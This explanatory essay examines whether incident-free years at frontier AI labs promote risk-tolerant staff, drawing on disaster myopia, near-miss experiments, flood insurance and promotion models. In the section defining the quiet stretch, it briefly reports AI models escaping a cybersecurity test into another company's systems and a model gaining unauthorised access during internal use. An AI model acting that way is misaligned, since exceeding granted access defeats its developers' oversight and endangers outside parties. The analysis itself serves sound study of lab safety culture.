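# Whether long incident-free stretches select AI lab staff for risk tolerance

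## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

The claim is that years without a serious accident help risk-takers rise at an AI company and cause cautious people to lose influence or leave. This would leave the company worst equipped to handle danger when a rare and very large failure happens.

The claim is about staff at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It borrows from an older worry that a long run of repaid loans may leave a bank's boldest lenders in charge just before loans start to go bad. Nobody has tested the claim on AI lab staff, so nearly all the evidence comes by analogy from banks and from industries that have had disasters.

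A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes major harm or acts outside its developer's control in the real world. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't, because of luck or a late safeguard. A quiet stretch is a run of years without a serious incident, even if minor faults occurred. A shock is a rare event that has very large effects and a probability nobody knows well.

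### The four links

The claim is a chain, and each of these has to be true:

1. Quiet years lower the danger that people at the lab perceive. (Economists call the extreme case disaster myopia, a habit of underestimating shocks that grows with the time since the last one.)
2. Rewards and promotions then favour people who take risks.
3. Cautious people lose influence or leave.
4. When the shock comes, the lab's safety capacity is low relative to its exposure.

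Safety capacity means the people, computing power, authority and time a lab has for finding and handling dangerous behaviour. Exposure means how much harm could follow if a safeguard failed. It grows as AI systems become more capable and more widely used. Because the claim compares the two, headcounts alone can't confirm or refute it. A lab can hire more safety researchers every year and still fit the claim if its exposure grows faster than its safety capacity. If safety capacity doubles while exposure quadruples, the lab has half as much safety capacity per unit of exposure as before.

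Any step in this chain could fail. Staff might grow complacent while promotions still go to whoever writes the best code. A lab might promote its boldest people while the cautious ones keep their jobs and authority. Or the cautious people might leave, but only after setting up rules and monitoring tools that can replace most of their work.

One step in the argument is stronger than it looks, though, because rewards may favour risk-taking even where nobody's sense of the danger has faded. A manager who skips a check ships sooner and, as long as nothing goes wrong, has the better record. Superiors who fear AI as much as they ever did could still promote on that record.

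### Risk tolerance, selection and learning

Risk tolerance is readiness to accept a given danger, and it can come from taste, belief or incentives. Suppose a manager wants to release a model although one safety test came back ambiguous, and her cautious colleagues put the chance of a serious incident at one in a hundred. She may agree with their estimate but mind the risk less than they do, which is a difference in taste. She may be unwilling to accept a one in a hundred chance but believe the real chance is one in a million. Or she may share both their estimate and their dislike of the risk, but have an incentive to release the model because her bonus depends on the release date and strangers would bear most of the harm.

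Someone at a lab might ship a risky model because they mistakenly believe it is safe, because they like taking risks, or because a badly designed bonus rewards speed. An outside observer sees the same release in each case, and the differences show only after a shock such as a serious incident. Someone who was mistaken about the risk then has reason to change course immediately. Someone who likes taking risks has much less reason to, and the bonus keeps rewarding speed until someone changes its terms.

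Selection changes who holds the jobs, while learning changes what the same people think or do, whether or not the lesson they draw is correct. Suppose ten people vote on releases and six of them are cautious. If two of the cautious ones resign and bolder people replace them, selection has shifted the vote to six against four in favour of risk, though nobody has changed their mind. If all ten stay, but two of the cautious ones decide after a dozen smooth releases that they had been worrying too much, learning has shifted the vote by the same margin.

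The claim concerns selection, in which cautious people leave the lab, rather than complacency, in which the people who stay become less cautious. The difference matters most for how a lab recovers after a disaster. Complacent staff can become cautious again within a week, but people who left two years earlier now work elsewhere, and their knowledge of the lab's systems is out of date.

### Who works at a frontier lab, and who decides

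Capability researchers make the models stronger, and product teams turn them into paid services. Safety staff look for dangerous behaviour and work on preventing it. Security staff protect the lab's systems and models from theft and intrusion, and increasingly they also have to contain the models. Safety staff, and to some extent security staff, are the lab's risk controllers. Their job is to limit risk, like that of risk officers at a bank.

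Risk controllers usually advise on a release, and senior leaders decide. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which proposes bringing established risk management into AI companies, assigns the same roles for major decisions. Some labs add a check on senior leaders. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the published safety policies of twelve companies, gave 90% for these reporting channels to both Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Scores for risk culture were much lower, with eight of the twelve companies at 10% or below and Anthropic at 50%.

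Outsiders can see much less of how labs decide promotions. Presumably managers propose them and senior leaders approve them, as at most technology companies. If so, the people who judge a safety researcher's career are often the people whose release that researcher held up. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that safety teams, product teams and leadership have different incentives and information, and that a safety team can document a problem and still lack the authority to change the outcome. That would make loss of influence easy to miss, because a cautious person can keep the same job, title and salary while others take over the decisions.

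### What counts as a quiet stretch

The best candidate for a long incident-free stretch runs from late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, to July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Late 2022 is a sensible start because public use took off then, which increased exposure. The stretch lasted a little over three and a half years. That would be short for a bank, but it is roughly a third of the history of the frontier labs, which Barkett and colleagues describe as not much more than a decade old.

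The end date is easier to dispute. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that Anthropic had already disclosed a similar event in April 2026, in which its model Mythos gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" there. The stretch therefore seemed less free of incidents to some staff than to the public, which is a problem for the claim because its first link depends on what staff perceive.

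Under a stricter definition of an incident, the incident-free stretch may still be going on. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or badly injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Booth noted that the law did not compel OpenAI to disclose what happened in July.

Minor incidents were frequent throughout the stretch. The usual source for counting them is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded under 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The database's incident numbers extend the count to the end of the stretch. The batch for August to October 2025 began with incident 1153 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), and the batch for May to July 2026 ended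 with incident 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), which makes 466 new entries in twelve months.

These are counts of reports that editors processed, and Atherton warns against reading them as rates of harm. The last batch contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton searched for older cases there. The mix of categories is more informative than the total. Of the 148 entries in that batch, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 political influence operations, and 19 errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records. Only 11 fall under agentic systems and cybersecurity, the category closest to what lab safety teams fear most. A lab employee could read the list and conclude that people misuse AI a great deal and that the models themselves stay under control.

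The incident record can also be read as showing improvement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs its own automated monitor of AI incidents in the news, notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they attract more attention. The volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used, but someone at a lab who saw incidents grow more slowly than the industry might reasonably feel reassured.

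The claim requires that staff not treat minor incidents as warnings. If hundreds of small harms a year kept people alert, perceived danger would not fall and the first link would fail. Safety engineers think small events should keep people alert. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the labs, takes from their field the lesson that near misses are often early signs of failures that go on to do significant harm. Barkett and colleagues instead expect every deployment that ends without catastrophe to widen what people accept as safe, so surviving many small faults could make people more confident than having none. Neither proposal includes measurements of how lab staff reacted.

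The line between minor and serious incidents is unclear. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) reports that people who track incidents debated how to define a "serious" one in 2024 but did not agree on a standard. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which two experts separately rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

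Some entries may not be minor. The database includes a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. Anyone who blames the AI for that strike would count it as a serious incident during the quiet stretch. So the stretch was quiet only in the narrow sense that, until 2026, the public knew of no event in which a frontier lab's model had escaped its developer's control and caused damage outside the lab.

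Underreporting can also make a period look incident-free. Cristina Banks, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. Banks was speaking of workplaces in general. If the same is true of AI labs, part of any apparently incident-free stretch is due to missing reports, and cautious staff who would have filed them have one more reason to feel unwelcome.

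### Rival explanations

Evidence that a lab's senior staff were more tolerant of risk in 2026 than in 2022 would fit at least four explanations besides selection.

Some researchers think it reckless to build frontier models at all, and presumably few of them apply to AI labs. Applicants may also become more tolerant of risk as a lab grows more commercial, which would change the staff even if nobody were pushed out. Surveying new staff on their first day would help separate these effects from the claimed one. If selection at entry explains everything, newcomers already show the full difference in attitude, and their attitudes on arrival do not predict who later rises or quits. The claim requires that, among people hired in the same year, those more tolerant of risk are later more likely to rise or less likely to quit.

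Commercial pressure is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. When a group of AI researchers resigned with public warnings in February 2026, CNN (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards IPOs. Pressure like that could drive out cautious people however long ago the last incident was. Promotions and exits should follow rivals' releases and funding rounds if commercial pressure is the cause, and the time since the last incident if the claim is right. But competition and the time since the last incident rose together between 2022 and 2026, so the two explanations are hard to separate over that period. A shock helps because it resets the time since the last incident without changing the competition. If cautious staff regain standing after July 2026 while competition continues as before, that will be hard to explain by commercial pressure alone.

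Hiring alone can also lower the share of cautious staff. If a lab of 200 people, half of them cautious, hires 800 more, a fifth of them cautious, it then has 260 cautious people out of 1,000. Their share has dropped from a half to about a quarter, though none of them has resigned or missed a promotion. Following the original 200 would help distinguish this dilution from the claim, which requires the cautious and the bold among them to leave or be promoted at different rates. Under dilution, those rates are the same.

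Finally, the same people may have changed their minds through learning. Only asking the same individuals repeatedly can show this. If they report more tolerance for risk each year, and their first answers do not predict who leaves or gains authority, then learning explains the shift without selection.

Several of these probably operate at once. In that case, the claim holds only if incident-free years themselves add some selection for risk tolerance.

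### How close anyone has come to a test

Barkett and colleagues make the nearest published argument. They apply to the labs an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Vaughan argued that when an organisation breaks a safety norm enough times without anything bad happening, the breach becomes the new normal. Barkett and colleagues contrast this with the "amoral calculator", a decision-maker who knowingly trades safety for gain. In the terms used above, Vaughan's managers tolerated risk out of belief, while the amoral calculator does so because of incentives. Both models can hold without anyone leaving or being promoted, so even a full confirmation of the argument would not show whether selection occurs.

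The argument also includes no new data. Barkett and colleagues call their work the first sustained application of Vaughan's idea to frontier AI, and describe its contribution as conceptual rather than empirical. They concede that safety researchers' departures are consistent with their account, but also with organisations adapting sensibly under difficult conditions. One test they propose is a systematic study of what departing staff have said in public. This would be useful, but it would cover only people who left, and detecting selection requires comparing them with those who stayed.

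An anonymous survey now under way comes closer to the right people. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, is asking employees of six labs how their companies manage risk and how they experience it. It plans to publish a report but has said it will not compare companies. A single anonymous round could show how worried staff are now, but not whether worried staff are promoted less or leave more often. That would require asking the same people the same questions some years apart and matching their answers with records of promotions and departures.

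The remaining evidence is testimony. Jeremie Harris, the head of Gladstone and a co-author of its report on AI risk, told TIME that the project had become a clearing house for frontier researchers who doubted that their own organisations would avoid catastrophe. These researchers sought out a sympathetic listener, so their views are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. But they still worked at the labs, and others there were concerned too. Fortune (2026) linked growing concern among researchers to a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs, including senior researchers. Some concerned people had clearly stayed through the end of the quiet stretch. A count of signatures can't show whether they made up a smaller share of the staff than in 2022 or had less influence.

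## How much does a run without accidents tell anyone about the danger?

Four years without an accident are weak evidence that an accident is unlikely. If an industry has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, its chance of getting through four years without one is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The quiet stretch that ended in July 2026 was slightly shorter than four years.

The same calculation, run backwards, shows which yearly chances of an accident are implausible given a quiet record. Statisticians conventionally reject a value if it would produce a record this good less than 5% of the time. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of four quiet years is (1 − p)⁴, which drops below 5% only when p is above about 53%. The record alone therefore can't rule out a 50% chance of an accident each year.

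| Quiet years in a row | Chance of such a record if the yearly chance is 10% | Yearly chances ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | above 95% |
| 4 | 66% | above 53% |
| 10 | 35% | above 26% |
| 30 | 4% | above 10% |

Even these figures are too generous, because they assume that the yearly chance of an accident never changes. Suppose it rises as models become more capable, from 2% in the first year to 5%, 10% and then 20%. The chance of four years without an accident is then 67%, almost the same as with a steady 10%. The record would look identical, but the latest year would have been twice as dangerous as under the steady rate, and the next would probably be worse. If this year's systems differ enough from last year's, only the current year counts as evidence about them, and the first row of the table applies.

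Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, use an old distinction in economics between risk and uncertainty to explain the problem. Under pure risk people know an event's probability with complete confidence, and under pure uncertainty they know nothing about it. Most events lie in between. A flood that comes once in 25 years is rare, but several hundred years of records from the same plain will give a good estimate of its probability, as long as the land and climate stay much the same. People can also work out a probability by understanding the mechanism, as they do with a fair coin. Neither method works well for economic shocks, because they are rare, the economy changes between them, and economists understand it imperfectly. Frontier AI looks worse on every count, since the labs are young, they replace their models within months, and researchers can't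 yet work out from a model's design how it will behave.

Their example of how badly a record can mislead is the market for foreign bonds in the United States. Of about 800 issues in the 1920s, only two had any interruption in payments, and those two paid interest until 1929 and 1932. By 1937, 84% of the bonds issued between 1920 and 1930 were in some degree of default.

An investor who correctly counted the failures among 800 bonds in 1929 would have put the failure rate at about 0.25%. But the bonds were not independent tests, because one depression could hit nearly all of them. A lab that points to millions of harmless conversations a day could make the same mistake. Those conversations are good evidence about ordinary use, but poor evidence about whether a model would behave differently in a situation nobody has yet put it in.

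### How calm becomes confidence

Guttentag and Herring asked why bankers let their exposure grow for decades and then lost so much at once. Their answer, which builds on a 1984 paper of theirs, combines two mental shortcuts. The availability heuristic, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Examples fade from memory, so a shock seems less likely each year even if its probability is constant or rising. The threshold heuristic is the habit of treating a probability as zero once it seems low enough, which managers do because they can't think about everything.

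Together these produce disaster myopia, and firms eventually stop considering the shock at all. Preparing for it then looks like pure waste. Firms take on more exposure and reduce their ability to absorb losses, and the staff who are supposed to limit exposure lose influence.

Competition doesn't correct the error, and may make it worse. A bank that completely ignores the shock can survive for decades if the shock is rare enough, and in the meantime it takes business from rivals that charge borrowers extra to build up a reserve.

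Guttentag and Herring list conditions that make people less willing to find out how large a danger is. Managers gain nothing from knowing if their pay depends on this year's results and they expect to be in another job before trouble comes. Firms that expect a government rescue also have less reason to look. The condition that best fits AI labs is the belief that one can get out quickly. Banks in the 1970s made short loans to foreign governments because they expected to see trouble coming and stop lending in time. The banks can't all do this at once, because a debtor country can seldom repay everyone at the same time. A lab may similarly assume that it can withdraw a model as soon as something looks wrong. Withdrawal would work for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it wouldn't help if thieves had already copied the model.

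By the 1970s, four decades had passed since the last wave of country defaults, and most of the bankers who remembered it were gone. Those who had read about it could tell themselves that the world had changed because the International Monetary Fund now existed. AI staff can similarly argue, whenever somebody brings up an old failure, that it involved an old model.

### Near misses as reassurance

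Labs do have minor incidents and near misses, but experiments on other groups suggest that these often make danger seem more remote instead of keeping it fresh in people's minds. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and only failure led to clearly different ratings. If superiors at a lab judge the same way, a near miss does no harm to the career of the person who caused it.

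In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt less danger, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other. A lab employee could therefore give the same probability of catastrophe for years while feeling safer and taking more risks, and the change would not show up in a survey that collected only probabilities.

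In 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and their colleague Matthew Cronin found the same tendency with hurricanes and floods. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent it. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action after a near miss.

But the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people make riskier choices when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, distinguishes "resilient" near misses from "vulnerable" ones. When people believe that good work prevented the accident (a resilient near miss), they take fewer precautions afterwards. When they believe that only luck prevented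 it (a vulnerable one), they take about as many precautions as they would have if they had not heard of a near miss.

Anthropic's staff could read the Mythos incident of April 2026 as a case where the company found the problem, or as one where it did so only because the model emailed a researcher. Nobody has measured which reading was more common. Participants in the experiments judged cases where their own employer, colleagues and careers were not at stake, so the results don't show how staff read the incident.

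### Flood insurance and fading fear

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) uses flood insurance purchases to study how perceived danger changes over years, which experiments can't show. It compares American communities before and after 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy the insurance, and the federal government sets the price, which barely changes after a flood. A change in purchases is therefore a reasonable sign that people have changed their minds about how likely a flood is.

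Purchases of flood insurance showed no trend before a flood. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its starting level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Costly floods raised purchases about as much as less costly ones, so people did not seem to be learning about the cost of damage.

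Gallagher also looked at communities that did not flood but shared a television market with one that did. Their purchases rose by about a third as much as those in flooded communities. Distance from the flood made no difference, and people reacted no more strongly when the flooded area had a flood history like their own. Local stations in affected markets ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. This roughly fits the availability heuristic, since a vivid report brings floods to mind whether or not it contains any information about the viewer's own flood risk.

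Could a well-informed homeowner behave like this? Gallagher tested the idea with a standard formula for learning from experience:

expected yearly chance = (floods seen + α) / (years seen + α + β)

Here α and β represent a person's starting belief, as if they had already lived through α flood years and β dry ones. If α = 1 and β = 9, they start with a 10% estimate of the chance of a flood in any given year. After 50 years with five floods, the estimate is 6/60, still 10%. One more flood year raises it only to 7/61, or 11.5%, because a single year adds little to a long record.

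Now suppose the homeowner forgets, and gives each year 80% of the weight of the year after it. The whole past then counts as about five years of evidence. Starting from the same 10%, one flood raises the estimate to 16%, and five dry years bring it back to just below 10%. Gallagher found that purchases followed this pattern, with a high spike and a quick decline, and that a model in which homeowners use the full record fit poorly.

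Individual forgetting may not be the only cause, however, because new residents may not know about floods from before they arrived. When Gallagher assumed that people learn only from floods during their own time in a county, and used the average migration rate of 5.5% a year, the model could fit the data without any forgetting. The direct evidence on migration was mixed. Flood insurance purchases fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties with high and low migration did not differ significantly.

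AI labs have grown fast. If most of a lab's staff joined after the last scare, first-hand memory of it can become rare there even though no one has forgotten anything. That alone would not be selection for risk tolerance, because the newcomers might be as cautious by temperament as the people they joined.

Fear also doesn't always fade at the same rate. In *Learning from experience*, Petkov and Ortega (2025) studied purchases after one large storm. The increase vanished after three years inside the official flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it. Perhaps people outside the zone had learned for the first time that water could reach them, while people inside had always known. If so, staff at a lab might remember an unfamiliar kind of failure for longer than a repeat of a familiar one.

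### What bankers expected

Bankers assess danger for a living, so they are a closer comparison with lab staff than homeowners, who rarely think about it beyond buying insurance once a year. But the evidence on bankers' beliefs is less clear.

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tested for disaster myopia among 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They measured risk-taking by comparing banks' liquid assets with their longer-term liabilities. Risk-taking rose from the mid-2000s until 2007 and fell in 2008 and 2009, and they conclude that disaster myopia helps explain the crisis. The timing fits, but they inferred bankers' beliefs from balance sheets, and a banker who saw the danger clearly and took the risk for a bonus would have produced the same balance sheet.

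Surveying bankers avoids that problem. Falato and Xiao (2022), in *Expectations and Credit Slumps*, compared bankers' forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from a Federal Reserve survey, covering 2005 to 2020, that asked senior loan officers whether their banks' loans would perform better or worse in the coming year. Their errors persisted for two years, and more strongly at large banks than at small ones. If the bankers had used all the information available to them, their past errors would not have predicted their next ones.

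That is evidence of slow learning, but mostly of too much pessimism after a crash, whereas the claim about AI labs is about too much optimism after a long stretch without accidents. Banks stayed too pessimistic for too long after 2008, and the banks that had been too pessimistic continued to lend less. In Falato and Xiao's model, slow learning also makes bankers too optimistic at the end of a boom, but their main evidence comes from the recovery. The loan officers surveyed were also told to assume that the economy would develop as most forecasters expected, so their answers don't show how likely they thought a crash was.

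Bankers can remember a crisis for years, even when they are optimistic about the near future. *Expectations and Bank Lending* (Ma, Paligorova and Peydró, 2021) examined forecasts that the largest American lenders gave the Federal Reserve for nearly every metropolitan area, one for normal conditions and one for a severe recession. Between 2014 and 2019, five to ten years after the recession of 2007 to 2009 ended, banks expected a severe recession to lower house prices more in the places that the earlier one had hit hardest. Yet they were more optimistic about those same places under normal conditions.

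Those memories affected lending. A firm's loan growth was 3.3 percentage points lower when its lenders' views of the severe case moved from the optimistic end to the pessimistic end of the middle half of the range. Average loan growth was 0.2%. Forecasts for normal conditions had no significant effect on lending. For a lab, this suggests that what staff think about the worst case could matter more for decisions than their general optimism about AI.

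Ma and colleagues don't claim to know whether the bankers' fears were reasonable, since beliefs about extreme events are hard to check. The forecasts describe how bad a severe recession would be, not how likely it is. Disaster myopia's central prediction, that the perceived probability of a shock falls year by year during a calm period, remains largely untested against bankers' own statements.

### When growing calmer is reasonable

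It is correct to become somewhat less afraid during a quiet stretch. In Gallagher's formula, again with α = 1 and β = 9, four years without a disaster lower the estimate from 10% to 1/14, or about 7%. Anyone who still said 10% would be ignoring evidence. But from the same starting belief, reaching 1% would take 90 quiet years, so a lab employee who started there and reached 1% by 2026 from the record alone would have lowered their estimate far too much.

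But the answer depends heavily on how firmly someone held the starting belief. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the initial estimate is also 10%, but it rests on the equivalent of one year's experience instead of ten. Four quiet years then lower it to 2%. Two colleagues can therefore start with the same estimate, see the same events, reason correctly and end up more than a factor of three apart. An outsider who hears one of them say 2% can't tell whether the estimate reflects disaster myopia or sound inference from a weakly held starting belief.

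Guttentag and Herring concede that when shocks are very far apart, correct updating leads to the same behaviour as the availability heuristic, with the perceived probability of a shock declining and eventually reaching zero. They also accept that nobody can prove the bias, even after a shock, because a bank that accurately judged a danger at 1% a year will sometimes go bankrupt and a bank that ignored it will usually survive. They rely instead on symptoms, as doctors did with many diseases before anyone knew the cause. One telling symptom is missing information. Banks in the 1970s routinely lent to countries without adequate figures on their existing debts, which suggests that the banks had given little thought to default. The equivalent at a lab would be a release decision made without an estimate of how much harm a failed safeguard could do.

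Lab staff also have evidence beyond the accident record. They run tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they see internal incidents that the public never hears about. Good test results can justify a lower estimate of the danger than a calculation from the accident record alone, and bad ones can keep people worried through many years without an accident. Test results may not fully carry over to real use, but a researcher who became calmer after reading hundreds of them is not necessarily relying on a mental shortcut.

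The theory also fits AI awkwardly because the frontier labs had no major failure of their own to forget before 2026, whereas bankers in the 1970s could forget the 1930s. Staff who feared such a failure in 2022 got that fear from arguments, experiments and perhaps fiction. It is unknown whether fears like these fade faster than memories of a real event. The flood evidence gives slight reason to think they might, since people who saw a flood only on television reacted a third as strongly as people in flooded communities, and for six years instead of nine.

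The case for a bias specific to AI labs is therefore weak, but the claim doesn't depend on one. Its first step requires only that people perceive less danger during quiet years, and both sound reasoning and bad habits tend to have that effect. But an estimate that was reasonably lowered on the evidence of 2023's models is out of date once the lab is running much stronger ones, because exposure has grown.

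These are all examples of learning, not selection. Homeowners stopped buying insurance and bankers revised their forecasts, but nobody lost a job for being cautious or got one for being bold.

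## Can promotions and departures make a staff bolder when nobody changes their mind?

In theory, a lab's leadership can become much bolder even if no individual's attitude to risk changes, as long as bold people have a small advantage in each promotion. The model below illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 bold and 1,000 cautious employees and holds one round of promotions a year. Each round promotes 50% of the bold candidates and 40% of the cautious ones, and only the people promoted are candidates in the next round. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of bold to cautious people by 1.25. The first round promotes 500 bold and 400 cautious people. After four rounds, about 63 bold and 26 cautious people hold the top jobs, so 71% of the leaders are bold.

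Now suppose that 15% of cautious staff and 10% of bold staff resign each year. That multiplies the ratio by a further 0.90/0.85 a year:

bold-to-cautious ratio after four years = 1.25⁴ × (0.90/0.85)⁴ ≈ 3.07

That ratio means that 75% of the leaders are bold.

| Years | Bold share with promotions only | With departures only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 51% | 57% |
| 2 | 61% | 53% | 64% |
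| 3 | 66% | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 71% | 56% | 75% |

Promotions account for most of the increase in a staff's boldness. For departures alone to have the same effect, 28% of cautious staff would have to leave every year, compared with 10% of bold staff.

Then a shock comes, and the lab fires half its bold leaders. The ratio falls to 1.53, and 61% of the remaining leaders are still bold. The firings have undone about two and a half years of selection. If the lab fills the empty posts from the level below, which is about 70% bold, the share rises to about 64%. To return to equal numbers through firings alone, the lab would have had to fire two thirds of its bold leaders.

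The result is sensitive to the size of the advantage. If 44% of bold candidates move up instead of 50%, the leadership is 65% bold after four years, with departures included in the calculation. Even the larger advantage would be hard to notice at the lab. An analyst would need about 385 candidates of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between promotion rates of 50% and 40% with a standard statistical test.

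### What the result depends on

The model assumes that boldness raises measured output in quiet years and causes losses only later, and that the people who decide promotions see results but not the risks taken to get them.

Suppose a bold manager skips some checks and delivers 12 units of work a year, while a cautious colleague delivers 10. Skipping the checks creates a 1% chance each year of an accident that destroys 500 units of work. On average the bold manager nets 12 − 5 = 7 units a year, so the lab would be better off with the cautious one. But the bold manager has a 96% chance of having the better record after four years.

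If skipping checks saves no time, both managers deliver 10 units. Promotions then leave the leadership evenly split, and departures raise the bold share to 56%. In some jobs cautious people may have the advantage, since a careless mistake in a long training run can waste weeks of computing time. If they had the 1.25 advantage instead, promotions alone would leave 29% of the leaders bold.

Losses that arrive before the promotion decision also weaken the result. If a bold candidate has a chance q of a visible failure that rules out promotion, each round multiplies the ratio by 1.25 × (1 − q). At q = 10% the leadership ends up 62% bold from promotions alone, and at q = 20% the advantage is gone. So the model predicts that people who are bold about rare dangers will rise, and those are the dangers that matter in a shock. It doesn't predict this for reckless people in general, because someone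 whose gambles fail every few years gets caught before being promoted.

The third assumption is the easiest to doubt, because people who work together closely presumably know who skips checks. A superior who knew about the 1% risk and the size of the possible loss would rate the bold manager at 7 and promote the cautious one. But knowing may not be enough, since the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments knew about near misses and hardly marked managers down for them.

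### Why contests favour risk-takers

In 2008 the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor published a model in which managers compete to replace a retiring chief executive. As Li and Tong explain in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, an overconfident manager in this contest underestimates risks, so takes more of them and is more likely to produce the best result. The board, which wants only to maximise the firm's value, mistakes that result for ability and promotes the manager, but fires them if it later recognises the overconfidence.

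Boldness helps a candidate win a promotion much more when there are many competitors. If every cautious candidate scores exactly 10 and every bold one scores 13 or 7 with equal probability, both kinds average 10. With one of each, the bold candidate wins half the time. With ten of each, a bold candidate comes first unless all ten gambles fail, which happens once in 1,024 contests. Many bold candidates also finish at the bottom, but that doesn't affect who gets the job.

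*A normative theory of luck* (2023), which reviews mathematical models of luck, credits the general result to the organisation theorist James March. March showed in 1991 that as the number of competitors grows, winning depends less on average performance and more on variability. This would apply better to hundreds of researchers competing to run a major programme than to a choice between two deputies.

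March and a co-author argued in 1977 that when an organisation repeatedly selects for skill, the survivors become so similar in skill that luck largely decides who advances. A small advantage from boldness could then be decisive near the top. But in their data on Wisconsin school superintendents, the chances of promotion or dismissal hardly varied between individuals. If careers at AI labs are equally random, boldness gives no advantage and the model's 1.25 should be 1.

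### What a great success says about judgement

People who took risks and won don't necessarily have better judgement, though a defender of the labs might argue that they probably do. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang tested a version of this argument in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. They found that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability, because people who often make extreme predictions will sometimes be right and will be wrong the rest of the time.

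*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the forecaster who correctly called six unusual events, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. That forecaster's predictions missed by 41.5%, while the others missed by 17.4% on average. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, made the most accurate forecast in the last period after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two.

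In 2012, Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that the very best performers can have less ability, on average, than those just below them. This requires early luck to make later success more likely, as when a popular song gets more airplay and so becomes more popular. *A normative theory of luck* illustrates the point with 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 saw their next single peak no higher than 40 to 45 on average, while those that had peaked between 22 and 30 did better with their next one. Something similar could happen at a lab if an early success earns a researcher more computing power and a larger team, which make the next success more likely.

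These results apply less directly to a quiet stretch, because Denrell and Fang's forecasters stood out by predicting something rare that happened. A bold manager at a lab does well because a rare incident did not happen, which leaves everyone with a clean record. Such a manager looks slightly better than average year after year, which attracts less suspicion than one spectacular win.

A more relevant model is in *When More Selection Is Worse* (2017), by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens. It starts with 50 firms, each with high or low skill, and in each period replaces the worst-performing 10% with new firms. No firm ever changes, so any change in the share of skilled firms is due to selection. Skilled firms steadily take over if each firm's luck is redrawn every period. But if each firm keeps the luck it started with, and that luck can be extreme, the share of skilled firms rises at first and then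 falls back towards half.

A firm whose luck is redrawn each period must pass ten different tests to survive ten periods, while a firm that keeps its luck passes much the same test ten times. For rare dangers, the labs' quiet stretch was closer to the second case. Every bold manager's yearly reviews benefited from the same absence of a shock, so four good reviews are little better evidence than one of how well that manager handles danger.

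### Evidence from chief executives

Chief executives are the closest group to AI lab staff in which researchers have tested the contest theory, though the two groups are very different. Li and Tong examined 1,063 changes of chief executive between 1992 and 2010, 707 by retirement and 356 by dismissal. They inferred confidence from how executives handled their stock options, a common method in finance. Someone whose wealth is tied up in one company should usually cash in options that have become very valuable, so researchers treat holding on to them as a sign of overconfidence.

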